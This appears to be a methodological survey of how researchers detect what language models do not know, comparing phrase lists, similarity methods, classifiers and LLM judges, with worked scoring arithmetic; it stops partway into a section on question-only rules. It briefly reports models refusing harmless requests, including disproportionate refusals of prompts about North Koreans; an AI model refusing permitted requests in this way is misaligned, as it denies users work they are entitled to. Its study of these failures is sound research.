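# Detecting What a Language Model Does Not Know: Hand-Written Rules and Trained Estimators Compared

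## What a detector of missing knowledge is asked to detect

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words are likely to follow others. It usually answers questions fluently, whether or not it learned the relevant facts in training. The model's knowledge boundary separates the questions it answers reliably from those it does not. A detector of missing knowledge tries to identify which side of that boundary a question falls on, so that a system can search the web, pass the question to a person or withhold the answer.

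Engineers build detectors of missing knowledge either by writing a rule by hand, such as a list of phrases like "I don't know" or a cut-off on how famous the subject is, or by training an estimator on labelled examples. Which works better depends on what the detector is supposed to find, and researchers use much the same vocabulary for three different things.

### Abstaining, unanswerable, unknown

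Abstention is a property of the response. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the subject, defines it as the refusal to answer a query and lists five ways of expressing it: the model responds that it cannot assist, disputes the question, offers several views without preferring one, identifies a risk and answers with a disclaimer, or declines for lack of knowledge or certainty. Only the last is plainly about ignorance. A model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with "I don't have enough information to answer this question" has abstained, even though almost any model has learned the fact.

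Being unanswerable is a property of the question. Nobody can answer "What did William Shakespeare eat on his tenth birthday?" because no record survives. Other questions are unanswerable because they rest on a false premise ("When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?") or leave out needed information ("How long is the drive?"). Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowing When Not to Answer* that it is unclear which of these types have similar representations inside a model, so "detects unanswerable questions" may describe several different abilities.

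Whether the answer to a question is unknown depends on the model as well as the question. The question "Who was mayor of Dayton, Ohio, in 1931?" has an answer in the city's records, but a small model may give a wrong name nearly every time while a larger one gets it right.

A detector can be right about one of these and wrong about another. A phrase list correctly finds an abstention in the France response, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model does not know the answer. If the small model confidently names the wrong mayor, the same phrase list correctly finds no abstention but misses the gap in knowledge. A detector of unanswerable questions should flag the question about Shakespeare's birthday and not the one about the mayor, so it does not help someone who wants to catch the wrong name.

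In practice, models often lack a fact without abstaining. In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked ten models about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. They explicitly told each model to express uncertainty wherever it was unsure, and separately established which facts it lacked. No model expressed uncertainty about more than 6% of the facts it lacked, so even a perfect detector of abstention would have missed at least 94% of them. The rate also varies with the language of the question. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B hedged on 51.5% of the facts it did not know in Arabic, and on 5.0% of those it did not know in English.

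Models also don't always abstain when a question is unanswerable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often fail to abstain even though they carry internal signals that the question is unanswerable.

A single confidence score is worst at separating the remaining pair, unanswerable and unknown. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) asked five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answerable and unanswerable questions, then sorted the results into right answers, wrong answers and unanswerable questions. Wagner then trained equally simple classifiers on either the model's confidence in its answer or its hidden state, the vector of numbers it computes at a given layer and position in the text. Scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

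| Signal | Right against wrong answers | Answerable against unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Confidence gives some indication of whether the model's answer is correct, but very little of whether the model should have attempted one. The hidden-state classifier for answerability detects whether a question can be answered, but it groups wrong answers with right ones. It still did so when Wagner left every wrong answer out of its training, so the labels alone do not explain the grouping. The correctness figures rest on small samples and have wide error bars. A classifier that saw only the words of the question reached 0.87 on answerability, so much of the hidden-state classifier's 0.97–0.99 comes from differences in wording between answerable and unanswerable questions.

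Published work does not always separate these targets. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out to map what particular small models know, but compares its confidence measure with other measures on three human-written datasets used to test for unanswerable questions. A good score on those datasets is evidence that the measure can detect unanswerable questions, but it is little evidence that the measure can detect when a particular model doesn't know the answer to an answerable question, such as who the mayor of Dayton is.

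### A formal definition

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the most explicit definition in their survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*. They represent a piece of knowledge k as a set Q_k of question–answer pairs that all express it. For example, every way of asking for the capital of France belongs to the same set. The model passes on a pair (q, a) if P(a | q), the probability it assigns to the right answer, exceeds a threshold ε. Testers use a subset of Q_k because nobody can try every phrasing.

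Three nested boundaries follow. The outward boundary encloses knowledge on which the model passes for every phrasing tested. The parametric boundary encloses knowledge on which it passes for at least one phrasing, tested or not. The universal boundary encloses everything humans know and can express as a question with an answer. Between them lie four types of knowledge:

- Prompt-agnostic known: P(a | q) > ε for every tested phrasing.
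- Prompt-sensitive known: P(a | q) < ε for some tested phrasing, but P(a | q) > ε for some phrasing in Q_k.
- Model-specific unknown: P(a | q) < ε for every phrasing in Q_k, although humans have the answer.
- Model-agnostic unknown: Q_k is empty, because no human has the answer.

The mayor of Dayton may be a model-specific unknown, and Shakespeare's birthday meal is a model-agnostic unknown. The four types don't fit the three targets exactly, because a question with a false premise is unanswerable as asked, but humans may know what is wrong with it. The notation also places all four types within the set of things known to humans, even though one type covers what no human knows.

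A bigger practical difficulty is that no experiment can confirm that a model fails under every phrasing of a question. Li and colleagues note that most existing methods aim at the outward boundary. In practice, then, "unknown to the model" means that the model does not reliably give the answer, which includes a good deal of prompt-sensitive knowledge as well as true gaps.

### Rules and trained estimators

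A rule is a detector written by hand, with at most a threshold tuned on data. A trained estimator has weights fitted to labelled examples. Either can take the answer, the question or the model's internal signals as input, which gives six combinations.

| What the detector reads | Rule | Trained estimator |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | List of abstention phrases | Text classifier trained on labelled responses |
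| The question | Cut-off on the popularity of the person or thing named | Text classifier trained on labelled questions |
| Internal signals | Threshold on the probability of the answer | Probe on hidden states |

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property from hidden states. It can be hard to tell whether a method is a hand-written rule or a trained estimator. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) subtracts the average hidden state of one class of questions from that of the other, then applies a threshold along the resulting direction. Applying the threshold resembles using a hand-written rule, but the direction is computed from labelled examples, so the method belongs with the trained estimators.

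The six differ in when they can be used and what access they require. A phrase list works only after the model has answered, a popularity cut-off can be applied before the model has produced a word, and a probe requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model through an interface rarely give. Few studies test a rule and a trained estimator on the same questions through the same change of subject or model, so readers mostly have to piece the comparison together from separate experiments, which often define "known" differently.

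### How researchers label a question as known

The method that takes the least computation is to ask the model each question once and grade the answer against a reference. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) does this, putting questions answered correctly in the "known" set and those answered incorrectly in the "unknown" set. One answer is weak evidence, because the model may have guessed correctly, or it may recall the fact only some of the time and have missed it on this attempt.

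*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) introduced the alternative that most later work adapts, a scheme called SliCK that samples many answers and sorts facts into highly known, maybe known, weakly known and unknown. The model never gets weakly known facts right in greedy decoding, where it takes the most likely word at every step, but it sometimes gets them right when sampling at random. Labelling by greedy answers alone would therefore count them as unknown. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), 5.3% of facts are weakly known and 15.8% are unknown, so about a quarter of the facts labelled unknown this way would be mislabelled.

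Sampling has a different problem, because the label depends partly on chance. Yang and colleagues ask each question five times and call the fact unknown if none of the five answers is correct. Suppose a model gets a question right 20% of the time. Each sample is wrong with probability 0.8, so if the samples are independent, all five are wrong with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. The rule therefore labels the same question unknown about a third of the time and known otherwise, with no change in the model. At a 5% success rate the chance of "unknown" is 77%; at 50% it is 3%. The rule is also lenient, since a model that is wrong four times in five will usually count as knowing the answer.

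Other cut-offs move the same question elsewhere:

- Aijaz and colleagues draw eight samples and label a fact known if at least 75% are correct, weak if at least 25% are, and unknown otherwise. The 20% question comes out unknown about half the time and weak the other half.
- *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter without Harming LLM?* (2025) varies the example questions in the prompt. A fact is unknown if the model is never right, highly known if it is always right, and maybe known in between.
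- *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) draws ten samples and sets a strict threshold of seven. The 20% question would reach seven correct answers less than once in a thousand attempts.

Labels are less stable for facts that fall between known and unknown. When Aijaz and colleagues drew fresh samples and labelled everything again, 98.9% of unknown labels stayed the same, but only 59.6% of weak ones did. Some researchers respond by leaving these intermediate cases out. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* filters out ambiguous questions, and Aijaz and colleagues tested their probe on known facts against facts with no correct sample in eight, where it reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. This is reasonable for training, but it inflates test results because it removes the questions most likely to confuse a detector. Aijaz and colleagues leave testing on the intermediate cases to future work.

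*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* gives some evidence that a sampling label captures knowledge and not only what the model tends to produce. The model did much worse after further training on facts that sampling had marked unknown than after training on an equal share selected using the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define knowledge differently, as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which some scoring method ranks the right answer higher. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and scored the candidates with a probe on the model's hidden states. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts, so any rule based on sampling would classify those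 facts as unknown.

Aijaz and colleagues argue against a large reserve of this kind because 91–98% of the facts they classed as unknown never drew a correct answer in eight samples. This argument seems weak to the extent that the knowledge Gekhman and colleagues describe would give the same result. The dispute matters little for a detector that decides whether to show a user the model's answer, because knowledge the model never outputs doesn't help the user.

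### Scoring a detector

Once every question has a label, a detector can be scored by counting. In a simplified example, 40 of 100 questions are unknown to the model and 60 are known, and the detector gives each question a 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 probability of being unknown.

| Detector's probability | Unknown | Known | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 36 | 40 |
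| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Three measures need a threshold. Suppose the system flags only the questions at 0.9.

- Precision is the share of flagged questions that are truly unknown: 24/30 = 0.80.
- Recall is the share of unknown questions that the detector flags: 24/40 = 0.60.
- The false-positive rate is the share of known questions that it flags by mistake: 6/60 = 0.10.

Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises recall to 36/40 = 0.90 and the false-positive rate to 24/60 = 0.40, and reduces precision to 36/60 = 0.60. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of questions that are unknown.

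AUROC covers all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unknown question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen known one, with ties counting as half. There are 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of one unknown and one known question. Each of the 24 unknown questions at 0.9 scores higher than 54 known ones and ties with 6, which gives it 57 points. The 12 at 0.5 get 45 points each, and the 4 at 0.1 get 18 each. The total is 1,980 points, so the AUROC is 1,980/2,400 = 0.825.

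Average precision is a common way to compute the area under the precision–recall curve. It is the sum of the precision at each step down the table from the highest score, weighted by the recall gained at that step. Here it is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.70. A detector that scores at random has an average precision of roughly the base rate, here 0.40, whereas its AUROC is 0.5 at any base rate.

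Calibration error measures how far the detector's probabilities are from the actual share of unknown questions. Of the questions given a probability of 0.9, 80% are unknown, a gap of 0.10. At 0.5, 40% are unknown, also a gap of 0.10, and at 0.1, 10% are unknown, so there is no gap. Weighting each gap by its share of the questions gives 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. With real scores, researchers first sort the probabilities into bins; *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses ten of equal width. Calibration is separate from ranking, so halving all the probabilities would leave the detector's AUROC at 0.825 but raise its calibration error to 0.17.

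### What the grader does to the score

All of these numbers depend on the labels being correct, and the labels depend on the person or program that judges whether an answer matches the reference. For years, researchers usually graded answers by word overlap. ROUGE-L, a measure designed for evaluating summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. It then combines the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that this sequence covers into one score. Researchers commonly count answers that score below 0.3 as wrong.

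An appendix to *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how scoring answers by word overlap with a reference can fail. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replies with a twelve-word sentence that ends with the reference answer, 1813. Only one of the twelve words matches the reference, so the correct answer scores about 0.15 and is marked wrong. On a question about the length of a television season, the answer "23 episodes" is marked correct with a score of 0.5, although the reference is "24 episodes".

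These cases are common. When Mistral-7B answered a set of real Google queries with no worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy was 7.8% as measured by ROUGE and 39.0% as measured by an LLM judge, a second language model prompted to compare each answer with the reference.

In the same study, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) then measured how the grader affects detectors' scores. These detectors look for wrong answers rather than unknown questions, but the labels for both depend on the grader in the same way. On the same set, a detector based on perplexity (roughly, how improbable the model found its own words) scored an AUROC of 0.852 under ROUGE labels but 0.584 under judge labels, losing most of its lead over chance. They report a drop of 45.9% because they divide the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the higher score, as is more usual, gives 31%.

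The cause is largely answer length. Long answers get low ROUGE scores whether or not they are right, so any detector that tracks length appears to find errors. Answer length alone scored 0.934 under ROUGE labels, higher than every other detector in the comparison, but 0.634 under judge labels.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that grading errors unrelated to a detector's scores pull measured AUROCs toward 0.5 without favouring any detector. They also prove that if the errors and the scores depend on the same feature, the ranking of detectors is skewed, and more data will not correct it. In their experiments with eight detection methods and seven graders, simple length baselines were competitive under overlap-based grading but came last under LLM judges. The choice of grader alone can therefore determine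 whether a crude rule beats a trained estimator.

The case for judges rests on agreement with people, and here the sampling of the evidence matters. Janiak and colleagues had three people grade 200 answers. The judge's agreement with them, corrected for chance, was 0.723 and ROUGE's was 0.142. But they had picked answers on which the two graders disagreed, so the figures show who wins the disputes and not how often each errs overall. Srey and colleagues drew 100 answers at random from each of three datasets:

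| Grader | TriviaQA (trivia) | SciQ (science) | PopQA (obscure entities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 85% | 55% | 95% |
| LLM judge | 98% | 94% | 97% |

Each entry is the share of labels that match a human grader's. Overlap is nearly as good as a judge on one dataset and close to useless on another. Srey and colleagues also found that probes trained on judge labels reached the highest AUROC. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025), a study of 37 models, also found that many measures of hallucination disagree with people and that grading by a language model works best overall.

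Judges also make mistakes. One that Srey and colleagues tried marked every statement about books as true. Santilli and colleagues add that if the same model serves as both judge and detector, the two may share mistakes, which is the length problem again but harder to spot. They advise checking a judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

Even with a perfect judge, researchers must decide how to count abstentions. The judge prompt in *The Illusion of Progress* includes the France example and labels it a refusal, and Janiak and colleagues count refusals as hallucinations. *CHORD* (2026), a method for detecting hallucinations, also has its judge identify abstentions, but groups them with the correct answers. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B refused 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions that Janiak and colleagues put to it, so this choice determines more than a fifth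 of the labels on that dataset.

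## Recognising "I don't know" in an answer

The most direct way to look for missing knowledge is to read what the model wrote. This works on any model, but it finds only abstentions, which may not come from a lack of knowledge.

Engineers recognise "I don't know" answers in four main ways. Searching the answer for stock phrases takes the fewest resources. They can also measure how closely the answer resembles a set of reference sentences, train a classifier on responses that people have labelled, or prompt a second language model to judge the answer. The methods that take more resources are usually more accurate, but their advantage in the tests below ranges from about one percentage point to more than sixteen. Much of this variation seems to come from how predictably the answering models word their abstentions.

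### Phrase lists

A phrase list takes a few lines of code. The program counts a response as an abstention if any listed string occurs in it.

In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 chat models to decline questions they would otherwise get wrong. They recognised abstentions by a handful of strings, including "i apologize", "not familiar with" and "i'm not able to", but not "I don't know". Such a short list can be enough when the people who write it also choose the model's wording. Here, the prompt and the training examples both used the sentence "I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer to the question", which contains two of the listed strings.

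Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, a test of how often 14 models make things up, mostly left the models to phrase their abstentions themselves. Their list has 26 entries, and some are very broad: "Unfortunately,", "I don't", "Sorry", "provide more". These catch "I don't know" and "Could you provide more detail?", but they would also match ordinary answers:

- "I'm sorry to hear that your flight was cancelled. The airline owes you a refund."
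- "Unfortunately, the ship sank on its first voyage, in April 1912."
- "Larger panels provide more power."

A list of phrases written for one purpose can work less well for another. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, studied models that refuse requests, and their list of phrases for detecting abstentions includes "illegal", "unethical" and "not permitted". Using that list on history questions would count "Selling alcohol was illegal in the United States until 1933" as an abstention.

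Phrase lists also miss abstentions that contain no stock wording. One prompt in *HALOGEN* asks about the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. A good response might point out that Watt died 25 years before Nietzsche was born, which rejects the premise without apologising or mentioning ignorance. For these prompts, Ravichander and colleagues therefore also asked Llama 2 70B whether the response confirmed that the meeting took place, and counted a "no" as an abstention.

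Even typography can make a filter miss refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) searched 360 responses for refusals by matching "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm not able", and by flagging anything under 50 characters. The filter found 91 refusals with a correction for apostrophes but only 71 without it, because 20 responses used a curly apostrophe in "can't" and the pattern used a straight one. All 20 were responses to prompts about North Koreans. The model refused those prompts 1.76 times as often as prompts about Americans, but leaving out the 20 responses would have reduced the ratio to 1.15 and hidden most of the disparity the study set out to measure.

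### Repairing a list

A common false alarm is a response that begins by declining and then answers anyway. Vasisht and colleagues found many of these when they made six models abstain from harmless topics, such as rivers. A typical response starts with "I cannot provide information on" the topic and continues with "However, here is some information".

An added rule detects responses that contain a listed phrase but then change direction and give an answer. The program first expands contractions, so that "can't" becomes "cannot". When it finds a listed phrase, it looks at the rest of the response. If the rest is longer than 100 words and contains a word like "however" or "but", followed by a word like "can" or "here" and not by "not", the program counts the response as an answer.

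To test the rule, they labelled a sample of responses by hand and kept 934, half of them abstentions. They also tried GPT-4o as a judge, once with instructions only and once with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning.

| Method | False alarms among 467 answers | Misses among 467 abstentions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 61 (13.1%) | 11 | 92.3% |
| Phrase list with length rule | 41 (8.8%) | 17 | 93.8% |
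| GPT-4o, instructions only | 55 (11.8%) | 5 | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o, worked examples | 37 (7.9%) | 24 | 93.5% |

The repaired list is as accurate as GPT-4o and costs almost nothing to run. The methods differ mainly in which mistakes they make. GPT-4o with worked examples wrongly flags the fewest answers as abstentions, but it misses more than twice as many abstentions as the plain list does.

This is close to the best case for a phrase list. In the simplest version of the experiment, the prompt told the models to reply with only the word "Abstained". Llama 3.1 used exactly that word 93% of the time and Gemma 2 82% of the time. Vasisht and colleagues also wrote the length rule after examining the plain list's false alarms, apparently on the same responses they used to score the rule, so the improvement might be smaller on new responses.

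### Similarity to reference sentences

A list can only match the exact strings on it. To allow for paraphrase, a detector can compare meanings using a sentence encoder, a model that turns sentences with similar meanings into similar vectors. The detector stores reference sentences u₁, …, uₙ that express uncertainty, and computes the similarity Sᵢ between the answer's vector and the vector of each uᵢ. If any Sᵢ exceeds a threshold T, the detector labels the answer uncertain.

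Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, used this method to score models on SelfAware, a dataset of 1,032 unanswerable and 2,337 answerable questions. They used the SimCSE encoder and set T at 0.75. A long answer with one sentence of doubt may not, as a whole, resemble any reference sentence, so they moved a window of length five along the answer and compared each piece with the reference sentences.

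GPT-4 reached an F1 score (a single number that combines precision and recall) of 75.47% on a sample of 100 questions, compared with an average of 84.93% for two human volunteers. It is hard to tell how much of this gap is due to GPT-4, because the score also depends on the detector. A model that expressed doubt in unusual words would lose points if the detector missed it. Yin and colleagues took their reference sentences only from GPT-3 and InstructGPT, two older families of models, and acknowledge that they may have overlooked ways that other models express uncertainty.

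Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches in *Knowledge of Knowledge*. Their detector flags an answer if it contains one of a set of reference phrases or if its SimCSE similarity to any of them exceeds a threshold. They used it to measure the effect of training Llama 2 models on questions with no definite answer. After this training, the F1 score of the 13-billion-parameter chat model rose from 0.545 to 0.788.

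However, the training answers to these questions began with the fixed phrase "The question may be unknown because". Some of the gain may therefore come from the model learning phrases that the detector recognises. This concern also applies to any study that trains a model to abstain in set words and then searches for those words, including *Alignment for Honesty*. It doesn't make the results wrong, but it makes a comparison with an untrained model that abstains in its own words somewhat unfair.

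Measuring similarity can also fail, because sentences with similar wording can differ in meaning. For example, "It was difficult to predict the winner, but Truman won" resembles "It is difficult to predict" but gives a definite answer.

### Trained classifiers and LLM judges

A refusal classifier is a trained estimator that reads the response, usually together with the prompt. Most recent ones are fairly small language models trained on labelled responses. An LLM judge is a general-purpose model that receives its definition of abstention in a prompt. The names can mislead, because some models called judges are trained estimators. The SORRY-Bench judge, for example, is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on human judgments of refusals.

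Two studies compare a phrase list with a trained classifier on the same responses. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, collected responses to the 450 prompts of XSTest, a test that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to annihilate bed bugs. Three team members labelled each response, and the team compared these labels with those from string matching and the WildGuard classifier. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, drew 200 responses from 32 models and had two people label them. They tested GPT-4o with a prompt and no examples, the SORRY-Bench judge, and a list of 31 strings from HarmBench, an earlier benchmark.

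Three other studies checked their detectors against human labels. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) compares seven instruments on 2,250 labelled XSTest responses and finds that the classifier GuardReasoner-8B is the most accurate. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tests an LLM judge on 100 responses, and *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tests a panel of three judges, including WildGuard, on 50.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest benchmark of unanswerable questions, with more than 35,000 from 20 datasets. It uses Llama 3.1 8B as an automatic judge, which receives a question and a response and outputs "yes" if the response abstains and "no" otherwise.

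The table shows how often each method matched the human labels.

| Test | Responses checked | Phrase list | Trained classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joad and colleagues | 401 to XSTest prompts | 90.0% | 96.3% | – |
| Quan and colleagues | 200 from 32 models | 77.5% | 90.0% | 94.0% |
| *Which Words a Model Fears* | 2,250 to XSTest prompts | – | 95.1% | – |
| *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | 100 responses to requests | – | – | 95.0% |
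| *Refusal-Gated Decoding* | 50 drawn at random | – | – | 90.0% (panel) |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Sample from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B | – | – | 88% |
| Ravichander and colleagues | 100 about impossible meetings | – | – | 83% |

The trained classifier beats the list in both direct comparisons. However, the figures from Joad and colleagues leave out the hardest cases because they cover only the 401 responses on which the human annotators agreed. On all 450, WildGuard matched the majority label 89.5% of the time. String matching agreed with individual annotators on 84.1–87.6% of all responses and WildGuard on 88.0–94.9%, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 89.7–95.3%. WildGuard therefore agrees with annotators almost as often as they agree with each other, and string matching is a few percentage points behind WildGuard.

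The panel also made its mistakes on the hard cases. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, it matched people on 45 of 50 responses, including all 39 on which the three annotators were unanimous. In all five errors, the panel called the response a refusal and the annotators had split two to one. The panel is therefore likely to overstate the number of refusals slightly.

The list did much worse in the test by Quan and colleagues, where it missed 41 of 94 refusals. Most of the missed refusals were worded indirectly and matched none of the 31 strings. The plain list in Vasisht and colleagues' test missed only 11 of 467. The lists are similar in length, and the most likely explanation for the difference is that the 32 models in Quan and colleagues' test used their own wording, while many of the models in the other test were instructed to use a particular phrase.

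### Refusing a request and admitting ignorance

Most of these tests concern models that refuse requests, often because the request is or sounds harmful. A model that lacks a fact tends to word its answer differently. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, two people labelled the features of 77 responses that did not comply, including whether each contained a hedge, and neither they nor the judge found any hedges. The judge's 95% accuracy on this material is therefore weak evidence that it would recognise "I'm not certain, but it may have been 1931" as doubt.

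Only the last two rows of the table concern questions that a model should decline because it cannot properly answer them, and these rows have the lowest accuracy. Admissions of ignorance may well be harder to detect than refusals, but the table can't establish this, because both tests used judges that are weak by current standards (Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 70B) and none of these studies tried the same judge on both kinds of response. The two rows are also limited evidence about questions like the one about the mayor of Dayton, which have an answer that the model lacks. *HALOGEN*'s impossible meetings have a false premise, and only one of the six kinds of question in *AbstentionBench*, about events after the model's training, clearly consists of questions with an answer the model lacks.

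Anyone who wants to detect admissions of ignorance should therefore label their own sample. The published figures for refusals are more useful for ranking the methods than for predicting their error rates.

### Responses that decline and then answer

Detectors and people disagree partly because they define "I don't know" differently. If a model writes that it cannot give information about a river and then gives some, Vasisht and colleagues count the response as an answer. *Which Words a Model Fears* counts it as a refusal because it contains a statement of refusal, whatever follows. *Alignment for Honesty* classifies any response with a listed string as an "I don't know", but still counts the response as correct in the accuracy score if it also contains the correct answer. No detector can be right under all of these definitions, so a difference of a few points between two studies may come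 from their definitions rather than their detectors.

The responses that divided the annotators in Joad and colleagues' study include three further kinds:

- Asked where to take a friend for dinner, the model asks what food the friend likes.
- Asked how to annihilate bed bugs, it states that as an AI it can't give specific pest control advice, then offers general information.
- Asked why black olives are so much weaker than men, it objects that food cannot be strong or weak.

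WildGuard labelled all three as refusals. Those labels are questionable if the aim is to measure refusal of requests. But Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention as refraining from a direct answer, which includes clarifying, adding caveats and pointing out what is wrong with the question. WildGuard's labels were arguably correct by that definition.

Kashif and colleagues recommend a third category for responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer. In one of their datasets, 36 of the 297 responses left after filtering (about one in eight) first mentioned that the model is an AI and then answered, which is enough to change a comparison between two models. The third category seems worth the extra work for a detector of missing knowledge, because these responses give the user a claim that may be wrong and a warning that may be only boilerplate.

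### From flagged responses to a rate

People often use these detectors to estimate how frequently a model abstains. Missed abstentions lower the estimate, and false alarms raise it.

In the test by Quan and colleagues, 94 of the 200 responses were refusals, a true rate of 47%. The phrase list flagged 57 responses, of which 53 were refusals, so its precision was 53/57 = 93.0% but its recall was only 53/94 = 56.4%. Using the flagged share as the refusal rate would give 57/200 = 28.5% instead of 47%.

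GPT-4o flagged 86 responses, which would give a rate of 43%. The SORRY-Bench judge flagged 100, which would give 50%. It is less accurate than GPT-4o on individual responses but slightly closer to the true rate, because its 7 misses and 13 false alarms partly cancel out.

If the error rates are known, it is possible to correct the estimate. Let p be the true share of abstentions, r the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate. The share of responses that the detector flags is

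q = r·p + f·(1 − p),

since it flags a fraction r of the abstentions and a fraction f of everything else. Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f).

Here the list wrongly flagged 4 of 106 compliant responses, so f = 0.038. With q = 0.285 and r = 0.564, the formula gives p = 0.247/0.526 = 0.47. This is correct, but only because r and f come from the same 200 responses.

The correction is less certain for a new batch of responses. An estimate of recall based on 94 refusals has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If the list flagged 28.5% of a large new batch, the corrected rate could be from about 40% to 58%, even if the models' wording had not changed.

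A change of wording causes larger errors. Suppose another model refuses 30% of requests and usually does so in stock phrases, so that the list catches 90% of its refusals. With the same false-positive rate, the list flags 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.038 × 0.70 = 29.6% of its responses. The list flagged 28.5% in the original sample, so the new model appears to refuse slightly more often, although its true rate is 17 points lower. Applying the old correction increases the error by raising the estimate to 49%. Recall has to be measured on labelled responses from the model being tested, and measured again after an update, since wording can also change between versions.

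Precision does not carry over either when the share of refusals changes, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. When 47% of responses are refusals, 93% of those the list flags are refusals. If only 5% of responses were refusals, precision would fall to 44%, because the list would have many more compliant responses to flag by mistake. This matters for detecting "I don't know" because models so rarely admit missing knowledge.

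The same arithmetic applies to LLM judges. Suppose the judge in *AbstentionBench*, which is 88% accurate, mislabels 12% of abstentions and 12% of answers. If a model abstained on 10% of questions, the measured rate would be 0.88 × 0.10 + 0.12 × 0.90 = 19.6%, nearly twice the true rate. Equal error rates would shrink the difference between two models by about a quarter but would not create a difference where there was none, whereas errors that depend on a model's style could.

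### Answers that contain no sign of doubt

All of these methods can detect that a model doesn't know something only if its answer says so. If a model names the wrong mayor of Dayton without expressing doubt, even the best of them will correctly report that it did not abstain. A judge with a reference answer could mark the name as wrong, but it would then be checking whether the answer is correct, not whether the model abstained, and a system that already had the right answer would not need to ask the model.

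Errors are also usually stated confidently, as the *UNCLE* results showed. An uncertainty marker such as "fairly certain" gives a detector slightly more evidence, but the accuracy of answers with such markers varies between datasets.

Some models express doubt in the reasoning before their final answer but leave it out of the answer itself. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. When they should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less on average, and they often invented information missing from the question. Kirichenko and colleagues normally gave the judge only the final answer. When they included the reasoning, the judge found more expressions of uncertainty, including when the final answer was definite.

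The judge had been checked only on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, not on either of the two reasoning models, so differences in style may account for some of the 24%. Both reasoning models also date from early 2025 and are far weaker than the best current ones, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

If a system can see the model's reasoning, searching it for doubt would catch some gaps in knowledge that the final answer does not show, but it would also raise more false alarms. In *AbstentionBench*, adding the reasoning lowered the judge-based precision, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work at length. A model that questions every step will express doubt even about facts it knows.

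## Judging from the question alone

Some detectors use only the question, because a confident wrong answer gives no sign of doubt. This also avoids generating an answer that the system would discard. But the question is the same whichever model receives it, so the detector has to use the fame of the subject, the kind of fact requested and the wording to estimate what the model learned.

Most of these detectors come from work on retrieval, in which a system searches a collection of documents, usually Wikipedia, and adds the best passages to the prompt. Searching takes time, and a passage about the wrong person can mislead the model, so engineers want to retrieve only when the model lacks the answer.

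### The popularity rule

Models mostly learn facts that appear often in their training text, and people write more about famous things. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, turned this into a rule that looks up the popularity of the question's subject and retrieves documents if that is below a threshold.

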